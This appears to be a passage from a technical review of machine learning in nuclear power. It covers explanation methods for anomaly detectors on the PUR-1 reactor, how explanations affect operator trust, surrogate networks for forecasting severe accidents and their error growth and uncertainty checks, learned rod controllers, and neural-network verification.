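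The researchers then altered 300 seconds of real recordings. When they added drift to the readings from the detector above the pool, its sensor weight rose well above the others, but its weights for individual seconds fell from about 0.17 to 0.145. Vasili and colleagues explain that the network focuses on the abnormal sensor overall but treats its individual readings as less useful for rebuilding the data. This is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. An operator who knew only that a high weight means trouble would misread the weights for individual seconds.

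The second-by-second weights located a 50-second spike to within three seconds at the start and two at the end. The sensor weights, which the study reports on a different scale that can exceed one, identified the three detectors that were wrong in one 20-second window but did not rank them by how long they had been wrong. The detector that was wrong throughout had a weight of 1.91, one that was wrong for about half the time had 1.17, and one that was wrong for only four seconds had 1.62.

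In another case the researchers raised the pool detector's readings while reactor power was also rising. More power produces more radiation, so the network treated the readings as normal, although it had flagged a similar rise earlier when power was steady. For the same reason, the network would miss a detector fault that coincided with a power increase.

### Dividing an alarm among its inputs

Attention weights exist only in networks built to have them. Feature attribution works on any model, because it treats the model as a box and measures how the output changes with the inputs. The best-known method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. The share of input i is

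φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where p is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. f(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and all the others have baseline values, which stand for "nothing unusual".

Suppose an alarm score depends on pressure and temperature. The score is 0.1 when both are at their baselines, 0.3 when only pressure is at its actual value, 0.2 when only temperature is, and 0.8 when both are. Switching pressure to its actual value adds 0.2 if it goes first and 0.6 if it goes second, so its share is the average, 0.4. Temperature's share is the average of 0.1 and 0.5, or 0.3. The two shares add up to 0.7, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.8.

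The Purdue group applied SHAP to PUR-1 in *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025). After a shutdown, between one and six of nine signals repeated earlier, steady readings for 100 seconds, as though the reactor were still at power. A network trained on normal recordings detected the anomaly, and SHAP divided the network's error among the signals. The method correctly marked between 95% and 99% of each falsified stretch. It flagged no signals in the first ten seconds, because the true and false readings had not yet separated, and it kept flagging signals for about ten seconds after the falsification ended. An operator might accept a ten-second delay, but it is longer than the two or three seconds that control rods take to fall.

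The result depends heavily on the baseline. The researchers used the readings they expected during a shutdown. The usual baseline, each signal's long-term average, would be misleading here because a reactor that has just shut down should be far from its average power. Their choice works if the program correctly detects that a shutdown has begun. If it is wrong, the healthy sensors will be the ones that differ from the baseline, and the explanation may wrongly identify them as faulty.

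### Tracing an answer to parts of the network

Attribution relates a network's outputs to its inputs but does not describe the calculation in between. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find the internal parts of a network that produce a given behaviour. Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, tried this on a small language model from Google with about a billion weights. To adapt the model to boiling-water reactors, Lee trained a small set of additional weights on 1,304 questions and answers, which another language model had written from official documents. The original weights stayed the same.

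Lee compared how strongly each neuron in one late layer responded before and after the adaptation, and picked the six that had changed most. Lee then silenced them by setting their outputs to zero while the model answered test questions. The answers were scored with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches the reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.027 and the adapted model 0.150. With all six neurons silenced, the adapted model's score fell to 0.139.

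That fall is statistically significant, so the six neurons contribute to the improvement. But it undoes only about 9% of the improvement, so most of what the model learned lies outside them. Lee compared the silenced model only with the intact one, not with a model in which six random neurons were silenced, so part of the fall may have occurred whichever six were chosen. Silencing one of the six alone made no difference, and silencing another alone slightly raised the score.

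Lee also assigns roles to single neurons, and says that one handles procedural logic because without it the model gave a nonsensical answer about when to switch from emergency procedures to severe-accident guidelines. A few such answers are weak evidence for a neuron's role. BLEU is also a weak measure, as Lee acknowledges, because it compares wording and does not check facts. An answer could score well even if it wrongly told the operator to open a valve instead of closing it.

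### Whether an explanation matches the computation

An explanation can name the right sensor without describing how the network produced its output. The direct test is to change whatever the explanation names and see whether the output changes as predicted, as Lee's silencing experiment did. The two Purdue studies of attention and SHAP instead introduced a fault and checked that the explanation identified it. This is good evidence that the method can locate such faults, but weaker evidence of how the network produced its output.

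Attention weights are part of the computation, but later layers can amplify or cancel their effect. To test how much the weights matter, one could make them all equal and measure how much the output changes. SHAP does something similar by replacing inputs, but the resulting mixture of actual and baseline values may be physically impossible, such as the pressure of an accident with the temperature of normal operation. Such mixtures lie outside the network's tested range, so the explanation partly describes how the network behaves in conditions that never occur.

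What each method can establish also depends on who needs the explanation.

| | Operator during an event | Investigator afterwards | Licensing reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attention weights** | Which sensors to check first, at almost no extra delay | When a sensor began to look odd, if a second method agrees | Little, since retraining can change what the weights mean |
| **Feature attribution (SHAP)** | Which readings drove the alarm, if the baseline suits the situation | The same event recomputed with several baselines | Signs that a network relies on an irrelevant signal, but only in the cases examined |
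| **Internal circuits** | Nothing usable in minutes | Possibly the part of the network that caused an error | Potentially reasons to expect good behaviour on new inputs, though current results explain only a small part |

The reviewer's column is the weakest. Attention and SHAP explain one output at a time, so even many good explanations of tested events give no guarantee about the next event. Circuits could in principle do better, because a mechanism that a reviewer understands should work the same way on untested inputs. Lee's experiment falls far short of this, and it used a question-answering model rather than one that processes sensor data.

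### Whether explanations improve decisions

Explanations are supposed to help people accept good outputs and reject bad ones. Asking people how much they trust a system doesn't measure this. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of drone operators' tools, records what people decide before and after they see the AI's advice. It measures how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

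Suppose an operator's first judgement differs from the network's in 30 events, and the network is right in 20 of them and the operator in ten. Without explanations, the operator switches to the network's answer in 16 of the 20 and keeps their own answer in six of the ten, and so is right 22 times. With explanations, the operator switches in all 20 but keeps their own answer in only two of the ten. The total is still 22, but the operator now catches a fifth of the network's errors instead of three-fifths. This would be a bad trade in a plant, because a network is most likely to be wrong in rare accidents.

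There is evidence that explanations can have this effect. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people who score sleep recordings rated their confidence in their own work at 8.4 on average, their trust in an unexplained AI at 7.3, and their trust in the same kind of AI with explanations at 8.8. The researchers took these ratings and the participants' comments as a strong sign of misplaced trust. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports that people tolerated a model's errors more readily when its process seemed transparent, though the sample was modest and the trust ratings were self-reported. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which trust rose but decisions became no more accurate.

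The experiments in *Engaging with AI* (2025), however, found no significant rise in trust from text explanations, and the review cites a survey that found inconsistent results across user studies for trust, understanding and performance. The most encouraging result for a control room comes from *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025), where telling participants about a specific weakness of the system, instead of justifying its outputs, improved performance. For the PUR-1 classifier, such a warning might be "unreliable when channels 3 and 4 are both suspect", but developers can warn only about weaknesses they have found.

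Nuclear work on the subject has mostly aimed to increase trust. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) ran user studies with plant experts on VIPER, software that lets people without machine-learning experience ask questions about a maintenance diagnosis, and said the purpose was to build trust. More trust helps only if the tool deserves it. *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model* adds a second classifier that examines how much each reading contributed to a diagnosis and judges whether the diagnosis is trustworthy. This could spare a busy operator from interpreting a chart of those contributions, but the second classifier also learns from examples and may fail on the same unfamiliar events as the first. Cho and Lee observe in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* that researchers have said little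 about how to present diagnoses to operators.

A plant could answer this question for its own tool by running tests in a simulator. The design of *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) would transfer well. Each participant judges eight answers from an AI, four of them wrong, and earns a bonus for every correct judgment. Because half the answers are wrong, someone who accepts everything scores no better than chance. Control-room tests would also need sessions in which the tool is nearly always right, because people learn to stop checking after months of good advice.

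### Models that need no separate explanation

The questions about faithfulness don't arise if the model is simple enough to read. A decision tree's explanation is the sequence of comparisons that led to the output, which is also the complete computation. With a tree ten levels deep, an operator sees at most ten comparisons for any alarm, and an investigator can repeat them by hand. The tree has at most 1,024 leaves, so a licensing reviewer can check every one, including those that no test has reached.

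Such a review could resolve the doubt about the edited PUR-1 data. If the tree checks only the trip button at 20-second intervals, it has learned to recognise the edit, but if it also checks whether power fell after the button was pressed, it has learned something useful. No test score can distinguish these cases, but a person could do so in an afternoon by reading the tree.

On PUR-1's combined data, the single tree matched the random forest exactly and took much less time to train. This result counters the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, which was also the impression that engineers took from the American conference described earlier. On plant signals alone, however, the forest did better across a range of settings. Dahm and colleagues chose the forest partly because they consider it explainable, but a forest of 100 such trees could have over 100,000 endings, and its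 output is a vote among 100 paths. They also classed logistic regression as unexplainable, although many statisticians would call its list of weights easy to read. By that standard, the two most readable methods were the single tree, which tied for first place, and logistic regression, which reached 83%.

This evidence is limited, because both perfect scores may come from an easy test and no deep network was included. The comparison of calibration monitors gives some support from a different task, since the network had no clear advantage over simpler models when the relationships between sensors were nearly linear. But a readable tree cannot replace a convolutional network for weld films, because each split would test the brightness of one pixel, which means nothing by itself.

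Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* reports that engineers at Argonne National Laboratory combined a diagnostic reasoning tool called PRO-AID with generative AI that presents the tool's findings in plain language. The diagnosis comes from a method that engineers can inspect, but the language model could still misstate it. Showing the original finding beside the generated text would let an operator notice any discrepancy.

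An assessor could ask a developer who proposes an opaque network for plant readings to train a small decision tree on the same data and report the difference in performance on events excluded from training. If the tree does as well, there is little reason to take on the extra work of justifying the network. If it does much worse, the assessor can use the gap to judge what the plant would gain by accepting a component that nobody can read.

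## Networks that predict the course of an accident

An operator who has diagnosed an accident also needs to know how it will develop and what each possible action would change. Engineers predict this with simulators, which are slow. The delay is most serious in a severe accident, which damages much of the reactor core. Such an accident can last for days, during which operators have to choose between several emergency measures. A surrogate model trained on many simulated accidents can produce a forecast much sooner.

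### Why the simulators are slow

A severe-accident code calculates pressures, temperatures, water levels and the state of the fuel in small time steps. These quantities affect one another, so the code often has to repeat a calculation several times before moving to the next step. In *Application and Limitations of Deep Learning for Predicting Severe Accident Progression*, Bae, Song and Kim (2025) consider the main codes too slow to support decisions during an event.

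ASSAS, a European project planned to run from November 2022 to October 2026, set out to build a training simulator, based on the French code ASTEC, that could simulate an accident in real time. According to ASSAS's *Developing a fast and accurate severe accident simulator thanks to machine-learning*, this required a speed-up of more than fourfold, which implies that an hour of accident took over four hours to compute. By April 2024, a simpler plant model and better algorithms had cut the running time to a third, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. In November 2025, ASSAS (2025) still listed significant acceleration as a requirement.

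Real-time speed is enough for training operators but not for forecasting, because the results would arrive only as the events happened. An operator comparing four possible actions needs four runs, all finished well before the predicted events would occur.

Engineers can do most of the computing before an accident by building a surrogate for the simulator. They run the simulator thousands of times and train a network on the results, and then need only the network to make a forecast. Bae and Kim (2023), in *Applicability Study of Deep Learning-Based Surrogate Model to Severe Accident Simulation*, report that most of their network's predictions took seconds at most.

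The network can also replace only part of the code, but this limits the gain. If the replaced part takes up a share p of the running time and becomes s times faster, the whole code becomes

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

times faster. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) describes a simulation of stars in which the replaced part took 59.5% of the time. Even an instantaneous network would have made that program only about 2.5 times faster. For a fourfold gain, the replaced part must account for more than three-quarters of the running time.

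ASSAS also considered a more cautious option, in which the network only provides a starting guess for the code's iterative calculations. This saves time when the guess is good. A bad guess wastes some time but doesn't make the result less accurate, because the code still solves the original equations.

Claims about speed depend on which method the network is compared with. The same work on solvers cites a survey of machine learning for fluid equations, in which 79% of the articles that claimed to beat a standard method had used a weak version of that method for the comparison.

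### A surrogate trained on 11,000 accidents

Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, trained a surrogate of the code MAAP for the OPR1000, a Korean pressurised-water reactor. All the accidents begin with the total loss of component cooling water, which cools pumps and other equipment needed to keep the core cool. The 11,000 simulations, each covering 72 hours, vary which equipment fails, when it fails, and when operators start three emergency measures, such as pumping in water from outside. Jeong and colleagues kept 1,100 of them for testing.

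In the main version, the network receives ten successive states of the plant, 15 minutes apart. Each state has ten control-room readings, including reactor pressure, water level and the highest temperature at the core exit, and ten on-off signals for equipment and emergency measures. The network uses attention, the weighting method described for PUR-1, to combine the ten states and predict the readings 15 minutes later. It then adds this prediction to its input, drops the oldest state and predicts the next set of readings. After 279 steps it reaches the end of the 72 hours.

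The surrogate's average error is 0.3% of each reading's range when it predicts one step ahead and 2.6% over the whole forecast. Jeong and colleagues did not measure how much time it saves. They describe it as a tool for studying accidents beforehand, not for guiding operators during one.

One reason is that the network receives the on-off signals for the whole 72 hours in advance. It can predict what happens if the feedwater pump stops at 33 hours, but not that the pump will stop. Some of the signals also depend on the accident itself. Emergency pumps, for example, start automatically when a reading crosses a set point, and those start times came from MAAP's record of the accident. For a new accident, someone would have to work them out without running MAAP first. When Jeong and colleagues froze the signals at their initial values, an earlier version of the network became useless.

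Jeong and colleagues also observe that developers rarely show which scenarios a surrogate's predictions are valid for. For example, *A Fuzzy Reinforcement LSTM-based Long-term Prediction Model for Fault Conditions* (2024) describes a network that forecasts 1,280 seconds ahead as suitable for practical use in nuclear plants, although the only accident it was tested on was a main steam line break.

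### How small errors grow

Because each prediction becomes part of the next input, errors carry over. Suppose every step adds an error e and multiplies the existing error by a. Then

Eₙ₊₁ = aEₙ + e

If the one-step error e is 0.1% of the range and always has the same sign, the error after 279 steps depends almost entirely on a. At a = 0.95, where the process damps disturbances, the error levels off at 2%. At a = 1 it reaches 28%, and at a = 1.01 it exceeds 150%, which makes the forecast meaningless. Testing single steps would not reveal this difference, because the one-step error is the same in all three cases.

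In the Korean surrogate, the root-mean-square error grew from 0.16% of the range at the first step to 8.3% at the last. The choice of time step shows the same effect.

| Time step | States in 72 hours | Average error one step ahead | Average error over the whole forecast | Failed forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 73 | 0.70% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 145 | 0.45% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
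| 15 minutes | 289 | 0.32% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| 5 minutes | 865 | 0.22% | 4.6% | 5.8% |

Here, a forecast fails if it is worse than a flat line at each reading's average for that accident. The one-step figures come from the earlier version of the network, but at 15 minutes the two versions hardly differ. Although shorter steps make each prediction easier, they make the whole forecast worse. Joo, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated prediction of severe accident progression*, found the same pattern with three other types of network. However, long steps can skip the fast events that operators most need to see, such as the water level falling below the top of the fuel.

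Training can reduce the growth of prediction errors. The earlier version was trained only on correct states, so its training examples never included its own errors. For the main version, Jeong and colleagues replaced the latest state with the network's own prediction in up to half of the training examples. The failure rate fell from 9.7% to 3.2%, although other training settings changed too.

### What an average error hides

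The Korean surrogate's average error was only 2.6%, but a few of its forecasts were very bad. Half of the forecasts had an error below 1.9%, and the bad ones raised the average.

Average errors also combine periods when conditions in the plant change slowly with periods when they change rapidly. In Bae and Kim's tests, the error peaked 18 hours into the accident, when the largest number of simulated reactor vessels failed. Joo and colleagues found accidents in which their networks missed peaks or trends in the water level and core exit temperature, even though the average accuracy seemed satisfactory.

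The direction of an error also matters. In the Korean study, the surrogate tended to underestimate rising readings, so operators who relied on it could think they had more time than they did.

For these reasons, Jeong and colleagues added a check on the core exit temperature. A forecast fails the check if its peak temperature is wrong by more than 100 kelvin, if it mistimes the crossing of 1,477 kelvin by more than an hour, or if it wrongly predicts whether that crossing happens. In one half of the test set, 3.3% of forecasts failed by the general measure, but 21.3% failed the temperature check. Conversely, the accident with the worst overall forecast had a peak temperature error of only 39 kelvin. An accuracy requirement therefore has to specify the quantity on which a decision depends rather than rely on a general score.

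### How the ranking of methods changes

Developers usually choose their own test data, which makes it hard to compare surrogates. *CTF4Nuclear* (Price, Riva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common benchmark in which an independent referee scores each method on data its developers never see. The first results cover one of five planned systems, a simulation of the Molten Salt Fast Reactor, which uses liquid fuel.

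The benchmark has 12 tasks. A perfect score is 100, predicting zero everywhere scores 0, and a method that produces no result scores −100. The table gives the average for each group of tasks, calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Clean data | Noisy data | Scarce data | New conditions | All 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PyKoopman** (fits nearly linear rules of change) | 59 | 84 | 78 | 43 | 71 |
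| **Repeating the last value** | 76 | 36 | 68 | 92 | 63 |
| **Reservoir computing** (a random network that trains only its last layer) | 90 | 88 | −4 | 85 | 57 |
| **LSTM** (a network with a running memory) | 40 | 55 | 53 | 45 | 50 |
| **Moirai-2** (a general forecasting model trained on other data) | 79 | −15 | 71 | 94 | 47 |

PyKoopman has the best average score of the five methods but the worst score under new conditions. Reservoir computing scores highest on clean and noisy data but produces no result on two of the four tasks with scarce data. Without those two tasks, it would average 89 and rank first overall, so its rank depends mostly on the penalty for producing no result. In a plant, this penalty should depend on what can take over when the method gives no result, as it should for calibration monitors.

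Only PyKoopman beat the baseline that forecasts no change. Price and colleagues attribute this partly to the data, in which the reactor changes slowly. The baseline's score of 92 under new conditions is a reason for caution about the scoring, because a forecast of no change would be badly wrong just before a pipe breaks. A real accident would also combine noise, scarce data and new conditions, which no task in the benchmark does.

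### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A surrogate would be safer if it warned when an accident left its tested range. Developers have three main ways to produce this warning.

Developers can train an ensemble of several networks from different random starting weights and compare their forecasts. Training fits every network to the training data but doesn't ensure that their forecasts agree on other inputs, so a wide spread suggests that an input is unfamiliar, meaning unlike the training data. For example, an input is probably familiar if five networks forecast peak temperatures between 1,190 and 1,210 kelvin, but probably unfamiliar if their forecasts range from 900 to 1,600 kelvin.

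This method is not guaranteed to work, because it relies on the networks making different errors. The experiments on common-cause failure give little reason to expect that, especially when all the networks learned from the same simulator. Jeong and colleagues trained four versions of their network, each of which failed on 30 to 53 of the 1,100 test accidents. They did not test whether disagreement among the four would have revealed the failures, and they list ensembles as future work.

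**Distance measures.** A program can also calculate how far a state lies from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance is

D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

where z is the list of readings, μ is their average in the training data and Σ describes how much they vary and how closely they move together. Suppose pressure and temperature usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above average, D is about 1.0. If pressure is one above and temperature one below, D is about 4.5. Limits on single readings would miss this strange combination.

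Jeong and colleagues averaged this distance over each forecast and used the average to decide which forecasts to accept. They set the threshold on half of the test accidents and tested it on the other 550. The program accepted 202 forecasts and sent the other 348 accidents to MAAP for a full simulation. Of the 550 forecasts, 18 would have failed, and the program rejected all 18. With 202 successes and no failures, the formula used for Sizewell B gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1.5% of accepted forecasts fail. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose this acceptance rule after comparing several on the same accidents.

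The check worked much less well for the core exit temperature. Of the 202 accepted forecasts, 26 (13%) still violated the temperature check. A randomly chosen failed forecast has a larger distance than a randomly chosen sound one about 90% of the time. For violations of the temperature check, the figure is only 58%, little better than chance.

The method assumes that forecasts are accurate when the states are familiar. This can fail because the program measures the distance of the *predicted* states, which will be familiar if the network wrongly predicts a mild accident. Averaging over time can also hide a short excursion. If D is 2 except for one hour at 10, the average is about 2.1, below the threshold of 2.25. The check also sends 63% of accidents back to MAAP, so the combination could be at most 1.6 times as fast as MAAP alone, even if the surrogate took no time.

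**Conformal prediction.** This method puts a range around each forecast, with a mathematical guarantee. Developers set aside m accidents, run the surrogate on each and record its error in, say, peak temperature. To cover the true value with probability 1 − α, they sort the errors and take the one at position

k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 550 accidents and a target of 90%, k is 496. If the 496th error is 90 kelvin, a forecast of 1,400 becomes a range from 1,310 to 1,490 kelvin, and the operator cannot rule out that the peak will pass 1,477.

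If the new accident is of the same kind as the 550, its error is equally likely to take any of the 551 places when the errors are ranked by size, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 496 smallest. As with the Sizewell B formula, this is true however the network works, and each accident counts as only one case.

A range of fixed width does not show when a forecast is less reliable. Developers can instead divide each error by the network's own estimate of its uncertainty, such as the spread of an ensemble, before sorting the errors. The ranges then widen where the estimated uncertainty is higher, and operators can treat a very wide range as a warning not to rely on the forecast. *ConfEviSurrogate* (2025) notes the resulting trade-off between coverage and width, since ranges too wide to be useful can easily reach high coverage.

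The coverage guarantee holds only on average over accidents. If 5% of accidents are of a rare kind, a surrogate can meet a 90% target even if its predicted range is wrong for every one of them. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) confirms that the method cannot guarantee coverage for a particular input without further assumptions. Developers can calibrate the surrogate separately for each kind of accident, but they must know the kinds beforehand. They also need at least nine accidents of each kind for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%.

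The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that the new case could have come from the same random draw as the calibration cases. *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics* (2026) identifies this as the only assumption about the data, but a real accident breaks it. In Joo and colleagues' simulations, equipment failed at random times, all equally likely, whereas at Fukushima Daiichi one tsunami disabled many systems together.

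Nuclear researchers have applied the method to problems where the assumption is more plausible. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Void Swelling Prediction* (2026) uses it to predict how much reactor metals swell under radiation, where the calibration cases can be real measurements. Jeong and colleagues leave applying the method to accident forecasts for future work.

### From network to simulator and from simulator to plant

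Almost all the errors so far are differences between a network and a simulator. An operator needs to know the difference between the network and the plant, which has two parts:

|network − plant| ≤ |network − simulator| + |simulator − plant|

If a surrogate is within 30 kelvin of MAAP and MAAP is within 150 of the plant, the surrogate is within 180 kelvin of the plant. Better training might reduce the 30 to 10, but the total would still be 160. More simulations can reduce only the difference between the surrogate and MAAP, and simulated tests of a protection system have the same kind of limit. The predictions of PUR-1's neutron model were much further from the measurements than from the simulation.

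The second gap is hard to measure for severe accidents because civil power reactors have had only three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi. Conformal prediction needs at least nine calibration accidents for 90% coverage, so developers cannot calibrate it on real ones. Comparing two codes gives some information about the error. If the temperatures predicted by MAAP and ASTEC for the same accident differ by 200 kelvin, at least one code is wrong by 100 kelvin or more, and a surrogate that copies that code perfectly has the same error. Agreement is less informative, because both codes may be based on the same experiments. Jeong and colleagues used a single code and did not compare their results with another code, an experiment or a plant.

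Test facilities provide real measurements without an accident. Lim, Lee and Bang (2026), in *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal-Hydraulic Surrogate Models*, trained a network on measurements from a Korean test loop with the main components of a pressurised-water reactor. The measurements covered normal operation, reduced power and a simulated loss of all electrical power. The network then had to forecast 77 quantities ten seconds ahead in two situations not covered by its training data. In one, an added heat pipe carried heat away from the upper part of the reactor vessel, and in the other, power and flow followed a new schedule.

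With its weights fixed, the network's forecast errors exceeded the researchers' warning level 56.8% of the time. This test involved no simulator, so the large errors came from the new conditions alone, and they appeared within ten seconds rather than three days. When Lim and colleagues let a program retrain and replace the network during the test, under fixed acceptance rules and with advice from language models, the average error fell by 19%, but errors still exceeded the warning level 35.8% of the time. Each replacement would also be a new system that a safety case had not covered.

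During a real accident, operators could compare each forecast with what happened next in the plant. A large difference would indicate a problem in either gap, but not which one. They could also restart the forecast from the latest readings, which would remove the accumulated error. Neither step helps with a sudden event that the network has not predicted, and both depend on sensors that may stop working once the core begins to melt.

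## Networks that control reactor power

A network that controls reactor power moves the control rods itself, whereas one that forecasts accidents affects the plant only if an operator acts on the forecast. Plants already have conventional controllers, which engineers tune separately for each reactor. Learned controllers attract interest partly because the growth of wind and solar power may require reactors on the same grid to change power more often. The reactor protection system remains separate and trips the reactor if the controller lets power rise too far, so a bad controller is less dangerous than a bad protection system, though the extra trips it causes still add to the risk.

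### One command for each change of power

Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a small language model to choose rod movements. The model receives the reactor's starting power and a target power, and writes six numbers: the target position, start time and speed for each of two banks (groups of rods that move together). KOMODO, a simulator of a pressurised-water reactor, then carries out the command and calculates the final power. The command succeeds if that power is within 5% of the target.

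The model has 360 million parameters and was pretrained on ordinary text. Lee and colleagues trained it further on simulated rod commands, first without the power values, so that it learned what a valid command looks like, and then with them. They tested each version on 2,000 simulated power changes. When they skipped the stage without power values, only 0.3% of commands succeeded.

| Training examples | Within 1% of target | Within 5% | Within 10% |
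|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |

The best version succeeded on every change of more than 10% of power, but on only 86% of smaller ones. At this failure rate, a plant making two small changes a day would miss its target about 100 times a year. The 5% tolerance is generous for small changes, because a program that never moved the rods would succeed whenever the requested change was below 5%. Of the 2,000 runs, 53 missed by more than 5%, so the study's statement that the worst error was below 2% cannot be right. The study also gives an error of 7.22% at the 99th percentile, which fits the other results.

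Lee and colleagues compared the model with two simple rules. The first multiplied the requested change by a fixed number and succeeded 40.7% of the time. The second used six such numbers, for different sizes and directions of change, and succeeded 75.8% of the time. It succeeded every time in four of its six categories but did worst on large decreases, succeeding only 16.9% of the time, because pushing its main bank deeper into the core had less and less effect. A rule that also used the other bank might close much of the gap. Lee and colleagues did not compare the model with stronger conventional methods, such as model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best next moves from a model of the plant.

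The test was also much easier than controlling a plant. The simulator executed each command, which is all Lee and colleagues mean by "closed-loop", but the model received no readings afterwards. An ordinary controller keeps measuring the power and correcting its errors. Only the final power counted, so a command could succeed even if the power overshot on the way. Every run in the main test started from the same power and rod positions, with exact readings and working equipment.

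Changing just one of these conditions made the results less reliable. Lee and colleagues trained another version to start from either of two sets of rod positions. Its largest error was 10.5% from the original positions and 21.2% from the new ones, while the main version's error never exceeded 10%. They suggest that in the near term the model could propose commands for a simulator to test and an operator to approve, but they do not present it as safe for a plant.

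### Learned control on real machines

Other researchers have trained controllers by reinforcement learning. According to Lee and colleagues, these controllers often follow changes in demand better than conventional ones with fixed settings, but the comparisons used simplified simulations. Reinforcement learning takes a great deal of trial and error, which no plant could allow on a running reactor, so the controllers have to be trained in a simulator. Their behaviour also depends heavily on how the researchers define the reward.

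Fusion researchers have moved learned controllers from simulators to a real machine, DIII-D in San Diego. It uses magnets to hold a plasma, a gas hot enough for its atoms to lose their electrons. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning controller that regulated the plasma's pressure, among other things. The controller set the actuator commands by itself, within fixed limits that protected the machine, and met its deadline of one update every 50 milliseconds. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that another controller kept the plasma's centre in place for three seconds, longer than in training. One version was trained with short bursts of heating at 2 megawatts but also worked under continuous heating at 7.5 megawatts.

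These experiments are good evidence that learned controllers can work on real equipment, even somewhat outside their training conditions, but weaker evidence about fission reactors. The experiments lasted seconds, while a power plant runs for months. A fission core also needs cooling long after shutdown, whereas a fusion plasma that escapes control soon cools and stops reacting, though it can damage the machine. At PUR-1, the fission research reactor described earlier, the digital twin can send commands only to a separate test rod.

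### A proof for two neurons

Formal verification can check a whole range of states at once, including states that have not been tested in any simulation or experiment. A network with two neurons is enough to illustrate how this works.

Suppose x is the amount by which reactor power exceeds its target, in percentage points, and can be anything from −2 to 2. The network's output, y, is the speed at which the rods move into the core, in steps per second:

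h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Engineers call this common type of neuron a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. When power is below its target, the rods stay still. When power exceeds the target by up to 1, the rods' speed equals the excess, and for any larger excess the speed stays at 1. The network's output, the rod speed, is therefore always between 0 and 1. Suppose the plant requires a speed of no more than 1.2, and a program has to prove that a network too large for anyone to read stays within this limit.

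The simplest method calculates each neuron's range from the ranges of its inputs. If x lies between −2 and 2, then h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1. The output must then lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove a limit of 1.2. An output of 2 would require h₁ to be 2, which needs x to be 2, and h₂ to be 0, which needs x to be 1 or less. The method includes this impossible combination because it treats the two neurons as independent, although they share an input.

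A verification program called alpha-beta-CROWN gets tighter bounds by keeping track of how each neuron depends on x. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain that it encloses each bent ReLU between two straight lines. For this range of x, suitable lines are

h₁ ≤ 0.5x + 1

h₂ ≥ 0.5(x − 1)

Subtracting one from the other cancels x and gives y ≤ 1.5. The lower line may have any slope between 0 and 1, and the program searches for the slope that gives the best bound. A slope of 0 would have given a bound of 2 again.

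The bound of 1.5 is still too loose, because a straight line cannot match a bend. The program can remove the bends by splitting the range of x at the points where they occur.

| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | x | 0 | x, so between 0 and 1 |
| 1 to 2 | x | x − 1 | 1 |

The speed does not exceed 1 in any of the three cases, which proves that the requirement holds for every x in the range, including untested values.

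Splitting takes more computation in larger networks. Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with 100 of them has up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. Splitting the inputs instead can also create many cases, since halving the range of each of 20 readings once makes about a million pieces. Verifiers save work by splitting only the pieces whose bounds are inconclusive. On a graphics processor, alpha-beta-CROWN can examine tens of thousands of pieces at the same time. It also looks for counterexamples, which are inputs that break the requirement. If it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample in the time allowed, the result is "unknown".

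### Proofs about a plant over time

A limit on rod speed does not show that the reactor will settle at its target. For that, the proof has to include the plant. Suppose that in each time step the excess power falls by half the rod speed:

x(next) = x − 0.5y

If the excess starts anywhere between 0 and 2, it lies between 0 and 1.5 after one step, between 0 and 1 after two, and between 0 and 0.5 after three. Each of these ranges is a reachable set, which contains every state the plant could be in at that step. If none of them includes a dangerous state, the plant is safe for those three steps.

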